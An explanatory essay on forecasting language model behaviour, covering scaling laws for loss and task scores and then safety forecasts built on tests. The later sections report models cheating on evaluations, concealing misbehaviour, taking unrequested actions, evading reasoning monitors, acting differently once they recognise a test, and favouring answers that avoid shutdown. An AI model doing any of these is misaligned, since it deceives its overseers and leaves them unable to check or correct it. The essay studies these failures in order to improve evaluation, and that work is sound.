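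## Scaling laws: predicting larger models from smaller ones

Before training a language model at many times the usual cost, a developer can learn about it only from smaller models. A scaling law, unlike a trend over release dates, uses inputs that the developer controls, such as model size and computing power. The developer can therefore test the law by fitting it to small models, predicting the performance of a medium-sized one, and then training that model to check the prediction.

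Scaling laws usually predict *loss*, which measures how badly a model guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, which is 1.39 for a probability of 25% and 0.69 for 50%. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and fitted their average loss with

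$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 16%. On logarithmic scales, this is a straight line, like the one through the spring readings.

The main models that Kaplan and colleagues used to fit their scaling law were all Transformers trained on text from web pages linked on Reddit, split into tokens the same way. Most also used the same batch size (the amount of text per training step). The fitted constants depend on all of these choices. If a developer switches to cleaner text, the loss might start lower or fall faster, and we can't tell which from the old models. The new model is outside the fitted conditions even if it's no larger than the old ones.

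Varying the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss, and testing on other kinds of text added a roughly constant amount to it. But *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that there is no settled explanation for why this loss follows a power law. Without one, developers can't use theory to tell which other changes are harmless.

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their own laws had to fail. One law predicts the loss for a given amount of compute, and another predicts the lowest loss that a given amount of text allows. Their training recipe adds text so slowly as compute grows that the first prediction eventually falls below the second, and the laws contradict each other. This happens at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.)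 In 2020 this was many orders of magnitude away, but DeepMind's model Gopher soon used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days. The calculation is a good example of setting a limit in advance, because it needed no data from beyond the limit.

### The 2022 revision

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and put the exponent at about 0.50. One of their three methods fitted the formula

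$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the cost of a finite model and of limited training.

Under Kaplan's exponent, a thousandfold increase in compute should go to a model about 155 times as large, trained on about 6 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's, model size and text should both grow about 32 times. If the two laws agreed at the starting point, a model sized by Kaplan's law would now be about five times too large.

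Hoffmann and colleagues tested their version of the scaling law by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer, so the improvement may not be due only to the change in model size and data. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale, and curvature in their data suggests the best models may be even smaller.

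They suspected that the disagreement came from Kaplan's schedule for the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one choice at a time. These are their results on one of two datasets. An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit.

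| Setup | Exponent for model size | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Optimizer settings tuned by size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

Matching the decay made little difference, so Hoffmann's explanation was mostly wrong even though the revised law was right. The larger errors came from choices that affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, was so long that some small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. Errors like these change the slope of the fitted line rather than its height, and the line still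 fits just as well. A forecaster who judged these fits by $R^2$ would have chosen the first row.

### How far the fit reaches

Small models need careful tuning before a scaling law becomes visible. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of 268 million. They saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. A law appeared with 64 combinations, and with 256 it predicted the larger models accurately. Letting the learning rate decay reduced the squared error on the test models by 98%. Porian found that decay hardly changed the best model size, so how much a training choice matters can depend on what is being predicted.

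The fit worked over about one order of magnitude in model size. Beyond that, laws fitted to separate samples of runs gave increasingly different predictions, mainly because their estimates of $E$ differed widely. Two hypothetical laws illustrate the problem, with compute $C$ measured in multiples of the smallest run.

| Compute | $2.0 + 2.0\,C^{-0.1}$ | $1.5 + 2.5\,C^{-0.077}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
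| 10 | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| 100 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.50 | 2.36 |

The laws differ by less than 0.01 up to a compute of 100, where the data might end. Closing the later gap of 0.14 would take about 26 times as much compute under the first law, even though the gap looks small.

Lourie and his coauthors ran into this problem when they compared two places to put a Transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. One arrangement, pre-norm, did better than the other, post-norm, at every size near the data. The fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win if each arrangement had its own $E$, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared one. The runs weren't enough to determine which assumption was right, so a claim about which would win at much larger sizes would have depended on the assumption chosen.

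In a much longer successful extrapolation, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, using the formula $L(C) = aC^b + c$, and tested it on internal code that wasn't in the training set. On the published chart, GPT-4's actual loss is very close to the predicted curve. This is strong evidence that a loss forecast can span four orders of magnitude of compute when a developer builds the whole training process to scale predictably. But OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training method, so other developers can't check whether their own recipes meet the same conditions.

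### From loss to task scores

Few people care about loss for its own sake. They want to know whether a model can write a working program, which requires a second prediction, from loss or compute to success on a task. OpenAI tried this too, on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it fitted

$$-\text{average of } \log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

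and registered its predictions before training finished. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method needs pass rates from small models, and very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, measuring its pass rate takes tens of thousands of attempts. Leaving those problems out was a reasonable abstention, although a new ability would be most surprising on them. The average logarithm of the pass rates also doesn't determine the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the average logarithm is the same as if it solved both 30% of the time, but the average pass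 rate is 50% instead of 30%.

On another task, Hindsight Neglect, the trend reversed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds. In the examples shown to the model, good bets always win and bad bets always lose. The test question then describes a bad bet that won or a good one that lost. Larger models had been doing worse, apparently because they learned to judge by the outcome. GPT-4 did better, so a forecast that extended the earlier decline would have predicted the wrong direction.

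Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, measured how common such irregularities are by checking whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple curve as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, they got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or improved in a sudden jump.

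The 39% describes one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't the chance that any given forecast will work. Trends can also differ between studies, as they clearly did for three of the ten tasks that appeared in two studies. CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A missing trend can therefore mean too little data, and it may be better to train another model before giving up.

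Changing the training text causes a deeper problem, because researchers must then compare models by their loss on some common text, and the choice of that text can change the result. When Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two training collections on CoQA, a question-answering task, one looked better when they measured loss on web text and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code.

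The link between loss and ability is much stronger when the training text stays the same. Lourie and Cho's 2026 paper relies on evidence that models with equal loss then have about equal abilities, even if their architectures or tokenizers differ. This is compatible with the irregular curves, because a developer can use it to compare two models at a loss that some model has already reached, but not to predict the score at a loss that no model has reached.

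*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that scores on single tasks vary a lot between checkpoints, especially for small models. Earlier studies found averages over many tasks and loss-like measures more predictable. But an average can hide large differences in how predictable the individual tasks are. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), the typical error in predicted MMLU accuracy is 1.7 percentage points for astronomy, 7.6 for college chemistry and 8.5 for global facts. Econometrics and formal logic also fit poorly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.5. Both are among the four MMLU subjects on which Chinchilla did worse than Gopher despite its better average.

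### How scoring hides progress and creates jumps

If the probability a model gives to the correct answer rises from 10% to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% across five model sizes, while the strongest wrong answer stays at 35%, then scoring each model's most likely answer as right or wrong gives 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The score doesn't show the progress across the first three models and then jumps at the fourth, even though the probability rose by 10 points each time. Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. If an answer needs ten correct steps in a row, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate for the whole answer from 11% to 60%.

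Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how multiple-choice scoring weakens the link between compute and results. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between score and compute for each question across the models in a family. On a science benchmark called ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that the offered choices added up to 100%, and it fell further when they marked answers right or wrong.

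Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how a model spreads probability across the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct choice 40% answers correctly if the three others get 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets the remaining 60%. A forecaster who predicts the 40% perfectly therefore still can't tell whether the model will answer correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these shifts among wrong answers don't cancel out over many questions. Switching to a Brier score didn't restore the lost correlation with scale either, because that score also depends on the wrong answers.

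They therefore suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer on each question, but those probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that such forecasts work. A forecaster can instead predict the probability of the correct answer and make no claim about accuracy. That's sensible for tracking progress, but it doesn't help someone who needs the whole program to run. Changing the metric also doesn't always remove a sudden improvement, and Lourie, Hu and Cho cite tasks on which it remained.

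Small models may also provide no signal. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that on some benchmarks, models rise above random guessing only at large compute budgets. If every small model scores about 25% on four-choice questions, a line fitted to those scores will be flat and look misleadingly precise.

### Breaks beyond the data

A more flexible formula can describe many of these irregular curves. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed one in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022):

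$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d_i}\right)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}$$

Here $x$ is the scale, such as compute or the amount of data, and $y$ is the error or score. The formula smoothly joins $n+1$ power laws. Each break has a location $d_i$, a change in slope $c_i$ and a width $f_i$. A small $f_i$ gives a sharp bend. With enough breaks, the curve can change direction.

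Each break also adds three constants that the forecaster has to estimate, and data from well before a sharp break contain almost no information about them. Suppose a break has $c = 1$ and $f = 0.1$. At half the scale where it occurs, the term in the product is

$$(1 + 0.5^{10})^{-0.1} \approx 0.9999$$

so the coming break changes that part of the curve by only 0.01%. Any realistic noise would hide this, and the data would fit equally well if the break came ten times later or never. With a wider bend, the effect shows earlier.

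In one example from Caballero and colleagues, a model learns to add four-digit numbers. It starts improving much faster at about 415 training examples, but the formula extrapolated accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720, about 1.7 times as many. They point out that for sufficiently sharp breaks, even infinitely many runs below the necessary scale wouldn't allow a perfect forecast.

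The formula can help a forecaster find out whether a break has already happened. If it has, the forecaster can give less weight to older points, which often add little after a sharp break. Like the tests for a structural break, the formula can't rule out a later break, so a forecast beyond the data has to assume that none occurs there.

### Tests at larger scale and after reinforcement learning

Some recent results for task scores are encouraging. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fits scores to both training compute and the amount of context given to the model. It used versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and reports that the fits carried over to held-out models spanning three orders of magnitude in compute.

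Scaling laws for the loss in the first stage of training don't cover the second stage, reinforcement learning. This second stage didn't always matter much. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after its training on human feedback. But developers now spend far more on this stage and use it to teach reasoning, so predicting its results requires separate scaling laws.

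*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that S-shaped curves fitted to the early part of a run closely match the final results. The model and training data stayed fixed, and the test problems came from the same source as the training problems. This is good evidence that such curves can predict the rest of a run, but weak evidence that they can predict a different run or performance on a new kind of task.

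*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes tests in new domains. It fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training and continued the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. One curve rises by the same number of points with every doubling of compute, while the other levels off. The two were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200, but the first then overestimated scores by a growing margin. A curve that keeps rising this way must eventually fail, because a model that scores 60% and gains 10 points per doubling would pass 100% at the fifth doubling. Even the curve that levels off was more reliable in some domains than in others, and single benchmarks were less stable than their average.

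*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a law to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and extrapolated it to one of 72 billion. Among the smaller models, larger ones did better from the start with the same compute. But the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps with the same compute. The law allows for this by letting the advantage of size level off. A rule that larger models always learn more per unit of compute would have wrongly predicted that the 72-billion-parameter model would lead from the start.

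### When the fit should abstain

The best guide to how far a scaling law can be extrapolated is the longest jump in compute on which the same training recipe has passed a held-out test. Suppose a developer fits a law to models of 4 and 34 million parameters, and the law correctly predicts the loss of a 134-million-parameter model. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size, so the test covered a 16-fold increase in compute. After refitting the law with all three models, the developer has some support for predicting the loss of a model with about 540 million parameters. A model with about a billion parameters would need 64 times the compute of the largest one tested, so the developer should either decline to forecast or train another model in between. OpenAI's result shows that much longer jumps can work, but it came from one undisclosed recipe.

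| Change | Forecast of loss | Forecast of a task score |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, same recipe, within the tested jump | Use | Use if the score passed a held-out test too |
| More compute, beyond the tested jump | Abstain | Abstain |
| Moderate change in width or depth | Use | Use if the score already followed loss |
| New architecture or optimizer | Abstain until small models give a new fit | Old link to loss may survive if the training text is the same |
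| New training text | Abstain until refitted | Abstain until refitted |
| New metric or number of answer choices | Not affected | Abstain until the old models have new scores |
| Small models at chance level | Not affected | Abstain |
| New or much longer reinforcement learning | Outside the law | Abstain, except for continuing a run within a tested range |

In some of these cases, the developer can easily resume forecasting. They only have to rescore the old models if the metric changed, and they can repeat the small runs if the optimizer changed. Resuming is harder when models score at chance on a benchmark, because the developer may have to train a much larger model to get scores above chance that a curve can be fitted to.

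## Safety forecasts used outside the conditions of the test

The simplest safety forecast comes from a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose testers put 1,000 independent requests to an AI system and it handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this clean result would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time. For $n$ tests it is

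$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 3,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure.

The tests must be independent for this to work. Suppose the 1,000 tests are 50 requests, each repeated 20 times. If each request either always causes a failure or never does, there are effectively only 50 tests, and the bound is 5.8%. But sending each request only once can also miss failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. For one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the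 requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Even a correctly calculated bound on the failure rate applies only if real uses come from the same mix as the tests. Suppose a model never fails in short conversations but fails in 5% of long ones, and the testers try 1,000 short ones. If a fifth of real conversations are long, the failure rate in use is 1%, though the formula still gives an upper bound of 0.3%. Further tests on short conversations would lower the bound without changing the real rate. If the testers had instead drawn their 1,000 conversations at random from real use, they would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of seeing no failures.

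### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Few developers can run millions of tests for every kind of harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore tried to predict failures among many thousands of requests from tests on a few hundred. They start from the fact that safe answers to two requests can hide very different risks. One request might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a trillion. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, $p$. The forecast has four steps:

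1. Estimate $p$ for every request in the test, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds, where $S = 1/n$, and convert it back into a probability.

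The slope $a$ is negative, and the score in the last step is $Q_\psi(n) = -(\log n + b)/a$. Converted back, the forecast of the highest elicitation probability among $n$ requests, $Q_p(n)$, follows a power law:

$$-\log Q_p(n) = c\,n^{-k}, \quad \text{with } k = -\frac{1}{a} \text{ and } c = e^{b/a}$$

Suppose that in the test, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The logarithm of this probability threshold then shrinks in magnitude by a third with every tenfold increase in requests.

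| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly find nothing, but the formula predicts that a million requests will include one request that produces the harmful answer about one time in fifteen. This forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the second measurement had been one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast would have been 1.4%.

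The straight line in the third step comes from extreme value theory. It corresponds to setting $\gamma$ to zero in the earlier flood example. Jones and colleagues chose this value partly by analogy with scaling laws and left testing the alternatives to later work.

The main experiment used 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four versions of Anthropic's Claude. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. When the line was fitted to 900 requests and used to forecast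 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates, which give developers false reassurance, made up 34% of the method's forecasts and 72% of the simpler method's.

They also tested whether the standing instructions developers write for a model could lead it to choose answers that increase its power or keep it from being shut down. The average forecast error was only 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the model favour the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

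These results are good enough to flag a risk that a clean test would miss, but too imprecise to certify that a rare failure won't happen. The longest jump Jones and colleagues tested was about three orders of magnitude. They suggest that the method could extend to billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a jump of six orders of magnitude. That would break the earlier rule for scaling laws, which is to forecast only as far as the longest jump that has passed a held-out test.

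### Changes in users, tools or the model

Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and their "deployment" requests from the same pool, and say they didn't study what happens when the two differ. An elicitation probability describes one model's response to one request, but the forecast also depends on how common such requests are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often twelve models produce extremely long or repetitive answers to artificially generated requests. They found that the estimates varied substantially with how they generated the requests, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

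Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

They then fitted a forecast to 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst case among the rest. But they split the requests at random, so almost every request in the larger group had another version in the smaller one. Meyer and Pebesma found the same problem with random cross-validation groups on clustered maps. A harder test would leave out all 25 versions of a request together.

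In the best check against real use, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They measured the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, then compared them with the rates after release. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time.

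For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall as the simulation, because many of the rates had barely changed. The simulation was more useful for the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer than that assumption in eight.

Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for information. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, and suspect the software that generated the replies. Without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. So a forecast can fail badly even when the model is the same and the users are similar.

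Using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a modest increase for such old data. But the paper cautions that none of its results show robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do, such as new tools.

| Change | Effect on the forecast | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different ordinary users | The mix of requests changes | Sample the new traffic and refit |
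| Attackers who adapt | They search for the worst requests instead of sending typical ones | Abstain on the rate; report what dedicated attack tests found |
| New tools | The same request can lead to actions that no test included | Repeat the test with the tools |
| Further training or a new model | Every elicitation probability can change | Repeat the whole test |
| Far more requests than in any checked forecast | The fitted line may bend | Abstain, or check a longer jump first |

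### When the model can recognise a test

Testers could match the users, tools and model exactly and still get a misleading result. All these forecasts share a structural assumption:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{request, test}) = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{request, real use})$$

*Evaluation awareness*, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, can break this assumption. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it classifies a situation as real use and 0.01% of the time when it classifies it as a test. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real uses for tests. Its failure rate is then about 0.02% in tests and 0.95% in use. The model has an 82% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, but a million uses would produce about 9,500 failures, three times what the bound allows. Running a million tests would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, but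 not of the rate in use.

A safety margin in one direction wouldn't solve this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might behave better during a test because it expects a grade, or worse because it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

There is strong evidence that models can tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, showed twelve models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked them which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. The scores measure what a model can do when asked directly, so they don't show how often it considers the question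 unprompted. They are also reliable only if the model answers honestly.

The results also depend on which conversations are sampled. All the models rated real conversations with Claude as more natural than those with models from OpenAI or Google, which can change the ranking of the models being tested. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of conventional test records as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The gap is probably so wide because many of the tests had obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

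Other studies count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test on an early version of a model can therefore be a poor guide to the finished one. But a tenfold rise in this rate doesn't show that the model's ability to recognise tests grew tenfold, or that its behaviour changed at all. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes about its own measurements that a low rate isn't evidence that a model is unaware.

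The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%, meaning the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it believes it is being observed and when it doesn't. It also cites a finding that awareness expressed in writing has a limited effect on behaviour. But Li and colleagues list several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that awareness has several distinct components and that a safety claim should specify which one the testers measured.

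A forecaster can't apply the average result to a new model, because a fifth of the models in the compliance study did have a gap. The sensible course is to measure the new model's gap and abstain if that isn't possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

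Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. In its conventional alignment tests, the model reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen more than 500 times as often as in real use. But ordinary conversations rarely contain the situations that worry safety researchers most, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Testers can build tests around dangerous situations instead, but those tests are easier to recognise.

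### Why fewer incidents could be worse news

METR (2026) wrote in June that it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models misbehaved much less visibly than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for it, and Sol also concealed some of its misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that Sol took unrequested actions more often than earlier models did, though still rarely. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work, Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to.

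METR was partly reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents, and argued that it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use extensively, for being willing to share incidents, and for not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

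METR's two conclusions are compatible. Suppose an evaluator assigns the following probabilities before testing a later model. If the tests then reveal almost no misbehaviour, the evaluator can rule out the second row and rescale the others.

| Possibility | Before the tests | After a nearly clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | 30% | 75% |
| Misbehaves openly | 60% | 0% |
| Misbehaves and hides it | 10% | 25% |

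The clean result makes good behaviour much more likely, but it also raises the chance of hidden misbehaviour from 10% to 25%. Suppose the later model is better at concealment, and the evaluator starts with 30% for good behaviour, 40% for misbehaviour the test would detect and 30% for hidden misbehaviour. The same clean result then leaves good behaviour and hidden misbehaviour equally likely. The meaning of a clean result therefore depends on how well the model could hide a problem, which the test may not measure.

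METR's reassurance about Sol also has a weakness, because the number of incidents that monitors caught doesn't show how many they missed. Forty detected incidents could be 40 out of 42 or 40 out of 400. Some of the incidents involved attempts at concealment, so the monitors caught more than careless mistakes, but it is an extrapolation to expect them to catch a more careful model. A developer can test the monitors by planting cases of misbehaviour and measuring how many they find.

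OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, resembles the case METR had warned about. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but also that it could evade monitoring of its written reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra is able to do this but not that it tends to. Even so, Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that the written reasoning is now less trustworthy for detecting misalignment. Astra's lower rate of violations is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same rate would have been for Sol.

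How often a model writes that it is being tested is ambiguous in the same way. Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without writing so. OpenAI's documentation for Sol raises both possibilities, according to Transformer.

The meaning of a signal can change even within one model's training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares early and late versions of a model. Reasoning about oversight increased during training, while most visible signs that the model was pursuing reward for its own sake stayed flat. A separate measure that doesn't rely on written reasoning indicated that this tendency had grown. The paper's most likely explanation is that reasoning about oversight had made the visible signs unreliable.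 If so, a forecaster who extrapolated from those signs would have wrongly concluded that the tendency was stable.

### From systems that can't cause a catastrophe to systems that can

METR focused on Sol's capabilities instead of its alignment because it considers limited capability the main thing that prevents current models from causing a catastrophe. This raises a problem for later models. In simplified form, the chance of a catastrophe is

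$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{able})$$

If a system isn't able to cause a catastrophe, we'll observe none, whatever it would do if it could. A perfect record therefore gives an estimate of zero for the probability that a system both could and would cause a catastrophe, but no evidence about whether it would if it could. A system with harmful goals might also have no reason to act on them while an attempt would fail. The first system that could succeed is outside the fitted conditions because it is able to cause a catastrophe and the earlier systems weren't. Nobody can safely run a held-out test on it, because a failed test might be a catastrophe.

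In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the analyst has to mark the outcome as one that may differ between the two settings. Results from weaker systems then can't give a failure rate for stronger ones without further assumptions.

Ability comes in degrees. A system that can't seize control of a country may still be able to delete a company's data or mislead its supervisor. Developers can observe how systems use these smaller opportunities, predict what the next system will do with slightly larger ones, and check the prediction before going further. If the predictions hold over many steps, that is some evidence that the next one will hold too, as it is for scaling laws.

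A known mechanism can also justify forecasting further beyond the tested conditions, just as mechanics justifies forecasting a pendulum's motion from a few seconds of data. OpenAI attributes Sol's unrequested actions partly to overeagerness to finish tasks and partly to reading instructions too permissively. If a training method rewards finished tasks regardless of how they were finished, it's reasonable to expect overeagerness in a more capable model trained the same way. Researchers can also test a model without giving it a real opportunity to do harm, by altering what it appears to believe about its situation, as in the experiments on awareness signals, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

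This reply works well for tendencies that appear whether or not a large-scale attempt could succeed, such as overeagerness, which shows up in ordinary coding tasks. It is much weaker for behaviour that depends on a good chance of lasting success, because no intermediate case provides that chance. A system could pass every smaller test and still behave differently in the final case. Experiments that alter the system's apparent beliefs could in principle reveal this, but their results are hard to trust unless researchers know that the system believes the situation is real.

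Evidence from weaker systems can support forecasts of specific, well-understood failures in somewhat stronger ones, but not a numerical probability that the first system able to cause a catastrophe will not cause one. Forecasters should decline to give that number, even when the record so far is perfect.

### How a safety case can lapse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear plant and railway operators use safety cases, and AI developers have begun to write them. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases across the AI industry. They argue that a case built on tests the model can recognise must allow for the fact that the model may behave differently in use.

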